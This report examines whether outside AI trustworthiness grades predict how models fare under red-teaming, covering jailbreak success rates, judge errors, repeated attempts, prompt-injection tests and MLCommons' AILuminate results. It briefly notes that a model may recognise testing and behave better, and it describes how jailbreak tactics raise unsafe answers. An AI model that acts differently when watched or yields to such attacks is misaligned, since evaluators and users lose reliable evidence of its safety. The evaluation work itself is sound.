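# Do third-party AI trustworthiness scores predict how models behave under adversarial testing?

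## What the scores claim, and what it means for a score to predict

A third-party AI trustworthiness score is a number, letter grade or rank that an outside body gives an AI model, or the company behind it, for safety, security or reliability. Auditors issue something similar, a certificate, for passing an audit against a written standard, usually one about a company's procedures. Many scores draw on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Evaluators run each benchmark the same way on many models.

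Buyers and governments act on these scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes benchmark scores as compact summaries of capability and safety that shape decisions about which models to adopt. Caban (2026) writes in *Measurement Without Validity* that deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance for AI agents (models that act through tools such as email or a booking system) depend on such scores. More outside assessment is coming. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American bills, executive actions and industry plans for it. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

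In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the same models behave badly, often by searching for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. The developer tries to prevent this with refusal training, filters and monitors. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing the unwanted behaviour. One can then check whether models with better trustworthiness scores also have lower attack success rates.

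A hospital group looking for an assistant to answer patients' questions and look up their appointments might find two models that do the job equally well. An outside rater has given one a B and the other a D, and the B model costs 50% more. The hospital's security officer expects that someone will eventually try to talk the assistant into handing over another patient's records. Paying more makes sense if B models resist such attempts more often than D models do, but not if the B reflects only a well-written policy document.

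### What the rater looked at

A trustworthiness score may measure a company's policies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), their evidence came largely from public policies, research, reporting and the companies' own disclosures. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned corporate buyers that these grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs in production, and suggested using them to compare vendors' governance instead. A company grade also covers everything the company sells, including models with different safeguards.

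Other raters look at a model's answers to a benchmark. That is closer to what the hospital cares about, but the result depends heavily on the benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024–25. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. The same model ranked last of the 18 at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of an agent's actions and label them safe or unsafe. It labelled only 4% of the harmless records safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model can score well because it is incapable rather than cautious. On R-Judge's headline metric, a model that labelled every record "unsafe" without reading any of them would score 0.690, higher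 than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored on it.

For a certificate, an auditor checks the company's procedures. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, covers how the company runs its AI work. The hospital learns that the company passed, but it doesn't learn an attack success rate.

Company grades and certificates can still predict how models behave under attack if good policies and procedures lead to good safeguards. That link is plausible but needs to be checked.

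### What "trustworthiness" covers

The most convenient definition for this purpose comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is for, and keeps doing it
- safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
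- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them
- explainable and interpretable: people can understand how it works and what its output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their information
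- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST, which is revising its framework, treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. Other lists differ from NIST's. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) arranges its dimensions in three layers and includes some that NIST does not list separately, such as environmental sustainability and human oversight.

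Adversarial testing covers only some of these seven characteristics. NIST puts adversarial use under security and resilience, and an attack on the hospital's assistant would also involve privacy and perhaps safety. Explainability does little to stop an attacker. A rater who averages all seven can therefore raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to the hospital's worry, and the average will look just as reliable.

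Averaging fits poorly with NIST's own description of trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is closer to a minimum than a mean. NIST took a similar approach when it planned CoRIx, an instrument for measuring how well a system holds up in varied real-world settings. Its slides on the plan specify a tree of summaries, "not a single real-valued score", with red teaming as one input. In the worked example, a risk dimension scores 0.454 in ordinary field use and 0.838 in red teaming, and the summary above them in the tree keeps the higher figure. An average would have been about 0.65, which would have obscured the red-team result.

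### Predicting the order and predicting the failure rate

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score fixed beforehand agrees with an outcome measured later. Psychologists developed the term for exams and aptitude tests, where they correlate people's scores with their later performance at whatever the test was meant to forecast. If the score and outcome are collected at about the same time, the term is concurrent validity, which involves no forecast. For AI, Caban defines predictive validity as whether an evaluation score predicts performance in real-world deployment. Red-teaming results can stand in for that outcome, though they contain errors of their own.

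*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time and still systematically miss much of what it should cover. Caban adds a rough model of how losses compound in producing an agent's score. If a pipeline loses 30% of the valid signal when someone writes the tasks, 20% when simulated users replace real ones and 25% when an automated judge marks the results, 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. The percentages are illustrative, and Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem.

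Agreement with another benchmark also doesn't show that a benchmark is valid. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* notes that researchers have validated few benchmarks, if any, so a new benchmark may agree with an old one that is itself invalid. Validation eventually requires comparing scores with an outcome measured outside the benchmarks.

Agreement with that outcome has two parts. Discrimination means that the score ranks systems correctly from safer to less safe. Calibration means that a given grade corresponds to a stable, known failure rate. A score can have one without the other, as an example with five invented models shows.

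| Model | Grade | Attack success rate | Rate for last year's model with the same grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 22% | 2% |
| Q | B | 24% | 9% |
| R | C | 25% | 11% |
| S | D | 61% | 12% |
| T | F | 90% | 35% |

In both years, models with lower grades had higher attack success rates. But the rate was 2% for last year's A model and 22% for this year's, which is higher than the rate for last year's D model. The gaps between grades are also uneven, with this year's rate rising by three percentage points from A to C and by 36 from C to D.

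How much this matters depends on the decision. If the hospital has to pick one of the two models, it can use a correct ranking to choose the safer one, but not to judge whether the difference is worth the price. If it is deciding whether to give any model access to patient records, it needs to know how often a B model fails, and it may not be able to learn that even from perfectly ordered grades.

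Rank correlation puts a number on the order. The usual version, Spearman's rho, runs from −1 (the exact reverse) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). To work it out by hand, rank the models by grade, best first, then rank them by attack success rate, lowest first. For each model take the difference d between its two ranks. With n models and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

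Both rankings in the table are P, Q, R, S, T, so every d is zero and rho is 1. The formula uses only the ranks, not the percentages, so last year's column also gives a rho of 1, and scores can be very poorly calibrated even when rho is perfect.

Now suppose that P, the A model, is the easiest of the five to break, while the other four keep their order. P ranks 1 by grade and 5 by outcome, so its d² is 16. The others each move up one place and add 1 apiece. The sum is 20, so this one misplaced model brings rho down to 1 − 120/120 = 0. If P had only swapped places with Q, rho would have been 0.9. When systems share a grade, as often happens with letter grades, each gets the average of the ranks they jointly occupy, and rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

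### How a correlation can mislead

Sometimes a score already includes the outcome it is meant to predict. If a rater gives equal weight to an attack test and to pure noise with the same spread, the combined score will correlate with the attack test at about 0.71, even though half of it is noise. Real cases are less crude. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found the strongest link, +0.72 across 19 models, between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues treat the result as agreement between two measures of one behaviour, not as evidence of general safety. The result is still useful, but it is narrower than it looks. Company grades can have the same overlap. The Future of Life Institute, for example, includes safety benchmarks and resistance to adversarial attack in one of its six domains.

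A score can predict a red team's findings only if the rater gave it before reading them. Evidence collection for the AI Safety Index ended on June 3, 2026, so only attack results from after that date can test its grades as forecasts. By the time those results are available, the company may have replaced the model. Analysts can make a similar mistake by choosing what to compare after they have seen the data. Wang and colleagues planned their later rounds after looking at the earlier ones, so they label all their analyses exploratory.

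A third problem, unlike the first two, can make a useful score look useless. If the rated systems are nearly alike, which statisticians call restricted range, small chance differences decide their order and the correlation shrinks. When Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with a single jailbreak template, 11 refused every request and tied for the top score. AgentHarm's correlation with that test was +0.50. When they averaged over three templates, no model had a perfect score, and the correlation was the +0.72 above. Grades can bunch up too. In the index's Existential Safety domain, six of the nine companies got an F, so there is no order among those six to check.

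### How many systems it takes

Even in a clean comparison, the grades and the test results can agree by chance. Five models in random order will match the grades perfectly once in 120 tries on average, which is rare enough to be interesting. But a rho of 0.9 or higher comes up five times in 120, and a rho of −0.9 or lower is equally likely. Together that is about 8%, so with five models, anything short of a perfect order misses the usual 5% threshold for significance.

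Researchers commonly plan for 80% power at the 5% level, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation that exists and a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when none exists. The standard formula then requires about 29 systems if the true correlation is 0.5, and about 85 if it is 0.3. The table in *A Power Primer*, Cohen's 1992 guide for behavioural scientists, gives 28 and 85 for these correlations, and 783 for a correlation of 0.1. These figures are for ordinary correlation, but NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* allows the same formula as an approximation for Spearman's rho.

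There are fewer than 29 frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, and the AI Safety Index covers nine. By the same formula, a sample of nine gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.82 or stronger, and very few ratings in any field are likely to reach that.

Counting models instead of companies adds less independent evidence than the number of models suggests, because models from one developer are likely to share training methods and safeguards. The 22 models in the study by Wang and colleagues came from nine developers, and six of the models were from OpenAI. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers, the 95% interval around their +0.72 ran from +0.17 to +0.97.

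Their study also gives two examples of how small samples can mislead. On seven models, AgentHarm scores and the R-Judge measure of recognising harmless records seemed to trade off against each other, with a rho of −0.64, but on 18 models the rho was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model samples from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The same R-Judge measure correlated at 0.85 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on the first nine models, but at only 0.16 on 20. The index also covers nine companies, and a correlation of 0.85 would have passed the threshold for a sample of that size.

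The same caution applies to null results. A study of 18 models has at least 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.62 or higher, so it may find "no significant relation" even when a score is moderately useful.

Before paying extra for the B-rated system, the hospital would want to know whether the rater's better-graded systems had failed less often than its worse-graded ones, whether each grade had corresponded to a stable failure rate across years and sets of systems, and whether the rater had set its scores before anyone knew the outcomes. An investor could ask the same questions about a credit rating.

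## How far red-teaming results can serve as the yardstick

Checking a score against an attack success rate requires trusting the rate. Testers make several choices before they can compute this fraction. They pick goals, such as getting the hospital's assistant to reveal another patient's record. They pick which attacks to try on each goal and how many times to try. They also pick a judge, often another language model, to decide which responses count as successes.

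Researchers also use "attack success rate" for two different fractions. One is the share of attempts that succeed, and the other is the share of goals that at least one attempt reaches, which shows how much a persistent attacker can get. The second can be many times the first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, distinguishes the two. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could find a successful attack in most scenarios.

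### How much each choice matters

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small models, using the same 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first and crudest judge counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model that follows a scoring guide and checks how specific and convincing the answer is. One family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the first judge, 62.7% according to the second and 2.7% according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of those responses from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

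For checking a trustworthiness score, it matters more whether the choice of judge changes the order of the models. Averaging each model's results over the eight attacks gives:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Language model with a scoring guide | 10% | 23% | 47% |

The models rank in the same order in every row, although Vicuna's rate ranges from 28% to 87%. Three models are too few to prove much, and on three of the eight attacks Qwen3 and Vicuna swap places depending on the judge. But the consistent order is some evidence that red teaming can be used to check discrimination even where the rates are too unstable to check calibration.

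The ranking of models can also change with the type of attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed frontier models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that simple tests fall short. The finding is still plausible, because a model may reliably refuse a blunt request but comply over a long conversation. Grades on AILuminate, a benchmark that comes in versions with and without attacks, also depend on the choice of attacks.

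The number of tries an attack gets matters about as much as the choice of judge. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack reached 64% of the goals on Vicuna and a rival attack reached 32%. When they limited both attacks to five responses per goal, which also meant narrowing the first attack's search, the first attack's rate fell to 16% and the rival's rose to 66%.

They also ran a test with no attack. When they sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests once, no judge counted any successes. When they sent each request 100 times, unchanged, the three judges found at least one success for 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests. The researchers' own informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Using the same test sets and judges doesn't solve this problem. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, so the attacks have different budgets.

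### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions from attack success rates that the rates can't support. In their view, a measured rate matters only as an estimate of something more general, the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds against the system. To define that probability, testers have to specify what counts as success, which population of goals they care about, and what resources the attacker has, including the number of tries.

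A comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. The two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each measured rate must accurately estimate its own probability, which they call measurement validity. They explain the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one wouldn't show which drug is better, no matter how many patients enrolled.

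Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two attacks very different numbers of attempts. It reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. But the new attack drew 392 responses to each request and needed only the most promising one to succeed, while the established attack got one response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent one model a set of unmodified requests 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, which used a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model. Much of an attack's measured success may therefore come from repeated attempts rather than from its technique.

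The second condition can fail because of the goals. In a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, between 31% and 52% succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activity and found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly be fine in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

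It can also fail because of the judge. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

reported rate = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, A and B, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On A, it catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, so attacks appear to succeed 46% of the time. On B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with real models, a study in which two judges often mistook safe responses from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones but rarely made that error with other models. Even when researchers use the same judge for every model, they therefore need to check its errors on each one, but they rarely do.

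Most of these examples compare attacks with each other. Testers who run the same attacks on every model, with the same budget, avoid much of the first problem, but they still have to decide what counts as the system. Anthropic made such a comparison in its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 5, using a benchmark of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Anthropic warned that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

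Red-teaming results can depend heavily on whether the test covers the bare model or the product with its safeguards. In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards, compared with 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either model. The gap without safeguards matters a great deal to a hospital that builds its own assistant on the bare model, but it may not matter to one that buys the protected product.

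### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that breaks on 0.3% of attempts has about a 26% chance of breaking at least once in 100 attempts. That chance is about 94% for a model with a 2.8% rate and nearly 100% for one with an 11.4% rate. The third model is 38 times as easy to break as the first on a single attempt, but less than four times as easy over 100 attempts, where it hardly differs from the second.

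Independence is doubtful, though, and real results are lower than the formula predicts. The table uses figures from Anthropic's system card and, for Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Testers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
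| Claude Opus 5 (coding) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

The main reason is probably that some goals are much easier than others. In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of those 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in just 13 scenarios. If the successes had followed the formula, they would have occurred in about 27 scenarios. Attempts can also be near-copies of each other, so when one fails, the next probably will too. Attackers who learn from each refusal have the opposite effect, because their later attempts are better than their first. Anthropic also notes that outside the laboratory, repeated attempts are more likely to attract attention.

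Because goals differ in difficulty, the number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Suppose attacks on model X succeed 1% of the time on every goal, while attacks on model Y succeed 20% of the time on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, for an average of 2%. Y looks twice as bad on a single attempt, but after 100 attempts at each goal, an attacker will have reached about 63% of the goals on X and 10% on Y. Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface offers a weak real example. When Claude Opus 4.8 used extended thinking, 7.14% of attempts succeeded and the attacker broke 7 of 14 scenarios. Without it, only 6.21% succeeded, but the attacker broke 9. With so few scenarios, that could easily be chance.

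For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing a curve of attack success against the number of tries. A hospital could then read off the figure for the attacker it expects, perhaps a curious patient who tries five times or a criminal who automates thousands of attempts.

### What noise does to a correlation

Even a fair comparison contains random error, and random error in either measurement makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Statisticians call this attenuation. Its size depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in a set of results that comes from real differences between the systems. One can estimate it by running the same measurement twice and correlating the two sets of results. Then

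observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome).

Suppose the true correlation between a trustworthiness score and resistance to attack is 0.8, the score has a reliability of 0.7 and the red-teaming result has a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.42, or 0.52. Even a score that tracked resistance perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.65. By the usual formula for 80% power, the noise also raises the number of systems needed to detect the correlation from about 10 to about 27.

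So a weak correlation between a score and red-teaming results may reflect noise in the results rather than a bad score. Raters shouldn't use this to excuse every weak correlation. Anyone who blames noise ought to measure how reliable the scores and the red-teaming results are, but few studies make that possible. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, did not repeat their full experiment to see how much the results would vary.

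The formula also corrects only for random error, so it doesn't help when a judge consistently misgrades one model's responses. If the rater and the red team use the same judge, their shared mistakes can raise the correlation.

### Models that change after release

The two measurements may also disagree because the model changed between them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of this. BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of 542 biology prompts written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144. Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt to each of 52 models ten times, and a jury of three language models marked the answers.

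They retested four leading models on July 2, 2026, a few weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and marking. Claude Opus 4.8 still refused 95% of the dangerous prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. With ten runs of each prompt, ordinary randomness can't explain changes of that size. Gemini moved from last of the four to second, and the rank correlation between the two runs is only 0.4. Shifts like these would disturb the order of all 52 models much less, because their scores ran from 5.6% to 96.4%, but buyers are usually choosing among the leading models.

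At least in Gemini's case, the change seems to have come from outside the model. None of its refusals in the first run came from a filter on Google's service, but almost all of them did in July. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while its refusals of dangerous prompts barely changed. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. SecureBio traced both changes to system-level blocks and found most other models steady. LatchBio, which runs its own biosecurity test, reports that the current version of Grok 4.6 does much better than earlier versions under the same name, and attributes this mainly to the model rather than to filters.

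BioTIER contains no jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how much resistance to attack changed over the same weeks. Still, an attacker has to get past whatever filter is running that day. A grade from June and an attack from November may involve different systems with the same name, so a mismatch isn't necessarily evidence against the rater.

### What a failed attack shows

If a red team gets a model to do something harmful and can reproduce the result, it has shown that the model can be made to do it. A failed attempt shows only that the team did not succeed with the methods and time it had. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, though testers eventually broke every system. Testers who stopped after one hour would not have broken the models that took 7 hours.

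How much a clean result proves depends partly on the number of prompts tested, as Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If none of 520 prompts produces harm, one can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That is not very reassuring for a hospital assistant that answers thousands of questions a day. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass the same test 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

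Ranking two models takes even more prompts. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of telling a model with a 1% harm rate from one with 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them, and the figures hold only if the prompts are independent. Real test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones.

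Kaur doesn't dismiss clean results, which are informative when harm is fairly common. A clean run of 520 prompts is strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful responses on average. Even a single harmful response would favour the lower figure. For rarer harms, where the higher rate is below about 0.13% and the lower is still half of it, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run.

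If a skilled attacker sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, they count as a single trial. How much evidence that trial provides depends on how well the attack separates safe models from unsafe ones. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure to break a model multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If another team also breaks 90% of unsafe models but breaks 85% of safe ones, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. To learn how good a team is, one can first have it attack a model known to be vulnerable, but Kaur found that laboratories almost never report such a check. The check would also overstate the evidence from a team's failure if the tested model can recognise that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

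Testers who fail to break a model can at least report a lower bound on the cost of breaking it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. This is more useful than "not broken", but the bound is the same for both models, so it can't test a score that ranks one above the other.

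## AILuminate: the same models graded with and without attacks

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies, universities and research groups, grades chatbots with a benchmark called AILuminate. In October 2025 it published two grades for each of 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One grade was based on harmful requests in plain words, and the other on the same requests reworked with known jailbreaks. Both used the same judge and grade bands, so a difference between a model's two grades should mostly reflect the attacks. When a rater and an unrelated red team test the same model, they usually use different requests, judges and grade bands.

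Both grades came from the same round of testing, so comparing them tests concurrent validity, not whether one grade forecasts later behavior. The grades also share requests and a judge, which makes it easier for the plain-request grade to match the grade under attack.

### How MLCommons builds a grade

AILuminate covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and specialised advice such as medical or legal guidance. Each test item is a single message, written as if by a naive or knowledgeable user. MLCommons publishes a practice set of prompts and keeps an official set hidden so that developers can't train on the real test. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 prompts and 109 tested models across the whole family of benchmarks. It also lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations in the working group, so some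 developers help to design the test used to grade their own models.

In the standard benchmark, a panel of language models judges whether each answer violates the rules. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the October results, uses a single language model instead. Some panel members couldn't read the longest attack prompts, and MLCommons had designed the panel for a setting where most answers are safe.

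To grade a model, MLCommons divides the model's share of unsafe answers by that of a reference system, a small open-weight model that performs well for its size. The cut-offs in the last column come from the results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

| Grade | Unsafe answers relative to the reference | Unsafe answers, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | (fixed limit) | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | half or less | up to 7.7% |
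| Good | between half and 1.5 times | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 46.3% or more |

These cut-offs imply that the reference system gave unsafe answers about 15.4% of the time. A model that answers 240 of 1,200 requests unsafely has a rate of 20%, or 1.3 times the reference rate, and is graded Good. If attacks double its rate to 40%, or 2.6 times the reference rate, its grade drops to Fair.

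A model can earn a Good while giving unsafe answers to more than a fifth of harmful requests. Goel and colleagues say that Good means a competitive level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot at the current state of the art. The grade is therefore useful for comparing models within one round, but the same grade can mean different rates of unsafe answers in different rounds. If the next reference system gave unsafe answers to 8% of harmful requests, a model with a 20% rate would get a Fair without having changed.

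### How far the grades fell

Goel and colleagues sent each model 1,200 plain requests from the public practice material, then applied every attack tactic to every request. The average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a drop from Good to Fair.

MLCommons calls this difference of 19.8 percentage points the resilience gap. It suggests that companies managing their AI under ISO/IEC 42001 set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before they release a system. The gap measures only the change, so a model that goes from 40% unsafe to 45% has a smaller gap than one that goes from 2% to 20%, even though the first is far more dangerous under attack.

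All 39 models had lower safety scores under jailbreak attacks than on plain requests. For 35 of them, the plain-request grade was higher than the grade under attack. Of those, 29 fell by one grade and six by two, including five that went from Good to Poor. Three models earned a Very Good on plain requests, but none got better than a Good under attack. The other four models kept their grade, though some may have done so only because they started at Poor, the lowest grade.

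Attacks lowered the share of safe answers by 15 to 26 percentage points in 11 of the 12 hazard categories. In the remaining category, sexual content, the share fell by only 6 points, but it had started at 59%, the lowest of any category. In the privacy category, which is closest to the hospital's worry about patient records, unsafe answers rose from about 15% to 36%.

The effects of different tactics varied much more. The two strongest had a large effect on the overall score, while the weakest had almost none. All but the weakest lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points, yet all but one of the tactics also made at least one model answer more safely. In a smaller test of five models that read images, one tactic worked every time against one model and never against another.

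The jailbreak grade gives every tactic equal weight, so adding weak tactics raises every model's grade. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend critically on which tactics they include. They also say the grade doesn't assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### Did the order survive?

If attacks had lowered every model's score by the same 19.8 points, the grades would have been badly calibrated for attack conditions but would still have ranked the models perfectly. Goel and colleagues did not report a rank correlation between the two scores, but their counts show part of the order. Since no model scored above Good under attack, all three Very Good models must have fallen, and they mention only one that fell as far as Fair. That gives the following breakdown.

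| Grade on plain requests | Grade under attack | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Very Good | Good | 2 |
| Very Good | Fair | 1 |
| Good | Poor | 5 |
| Good or Fair | one grade lower | 27 |
| Good, Fair or Poor | unchanged | 4 |

Two of the three best models on plain requests therefore also earned the best grade that any model got under attack, as did at most four of the other 36. If the two grades were unrelated, the chance of at least two of those three models earning the top grade under attack would be about 6% if six models earned it, and lower if fewer did. This suggests that the plain-request grade helps predict resistance to attack, but the evidence is weak because it depends on three models.

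The rest of the table is mostly compatible with the attacks lowering every model's score by the same amount. A uniform loss of 19.8 points would move every Good model to Fair and most Fair models to Poor. It could not move a model from Good to Poor, which takes a loss of at least 23 points, or leave a Good model at Good, which takes a loss of less than about 15. At most nine of the 39 models did either, so the results for at least 30 fit a uniform loss.

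The grades are too coarse to show much more. For two models to swap places by grade, one of the six that fell two grades has to drop below one of the four that didn't fall. That could have happened in at most 20 of the 741 pairs, but the number is low partly because so many models share a grade. The Fair band is 23 points wide, and models could have swapped places within it without changing the counts. By the usual power formula, 39 models are enough to detect a true correlation of about 0.44, so MLCommons could get a much better answer by correlating the scores it already has.

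In the published averages, ranking the 12 hazard categories by their share of safe answers, with and without attacks, gives a rank correlation (rho) of 0.87. Topics that the models handled badly without attacks usually went badly under attack too. This is little help in choosing which model to buy, but it would help a buyer decide where to add protection.

Goel and colleagues nonetheless treat safety and jailbreak resistance as independent characteristics, because resistance to attack is often considered separately from a model's core alignment and a system can be strong in one without being strong in the other. They propose testing this by counting how many answers change from safe to unsafe under attack and how many change the other way. More changes in both directions would suggest more independence. Their argument is a good reason to report two grades. But if the traits were statistically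 independent, a buyer could learn nothing about resistance from a plain-request grade, and the results for the three Very Good models make that doubtful.

### How much of the fall came from the judge

Goel and colleagues tested their judge on 921 items reworked with the attack tactics. The judge missed 17.1% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. They chose it as the best balance among five candidates and preferred false alarms to missed harm.

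The judge must have raised fewer false alarms on plain requests than those error rates imply. If it had flagged 29.7% of safe answers there, the reported rate would have been at least 29.7% even for a perfectly safe model, but the average was only 20.1%. A lower false-alarm rate is plausible because a plain refusal is easy to recognise.

If the 29.7% did hold for attacked requests, the judge's errors created part of the resilience gap. A model that answered everything safely would have shown a gap of about 10 points or more from false alarms alone. Correcting for both kinds of error would lower the average attacked rate from 40% to about 19%. This calculation is rough because the judge may have done better in the main run than on the test set, but it means that the size of the fall is much too uncertain to report to two decimal places.

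Goel and colleagues argue that grading relative to a reference compensates for the judge's noise. It does so for errors that affect every model equally in both conditions, but not for extra false alarms on attacked answers, because both grades use the same cut-offs. In its benchmark FAQ, MLCommons describes the judge's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

The plain-request grades may also be inflated because the requests were public, and some developers may have trained their models to refuse them. That training would improve grades on the plain requests more than on the attacked versions.

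### What version 1.0 found

The October 2025 release was a draft, version 0.5, and did not name the models. MLCommons planned to publish version 1.0, with named models and a better judge, in the first quarter of 2026. In February it instead released a classification of attacks, which it said was not a benchmark release (MLCommons, 2026). The accompanying paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), contains no comparative results. It explains that a ranking could have been misleading because nobody had yet analysed the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack.

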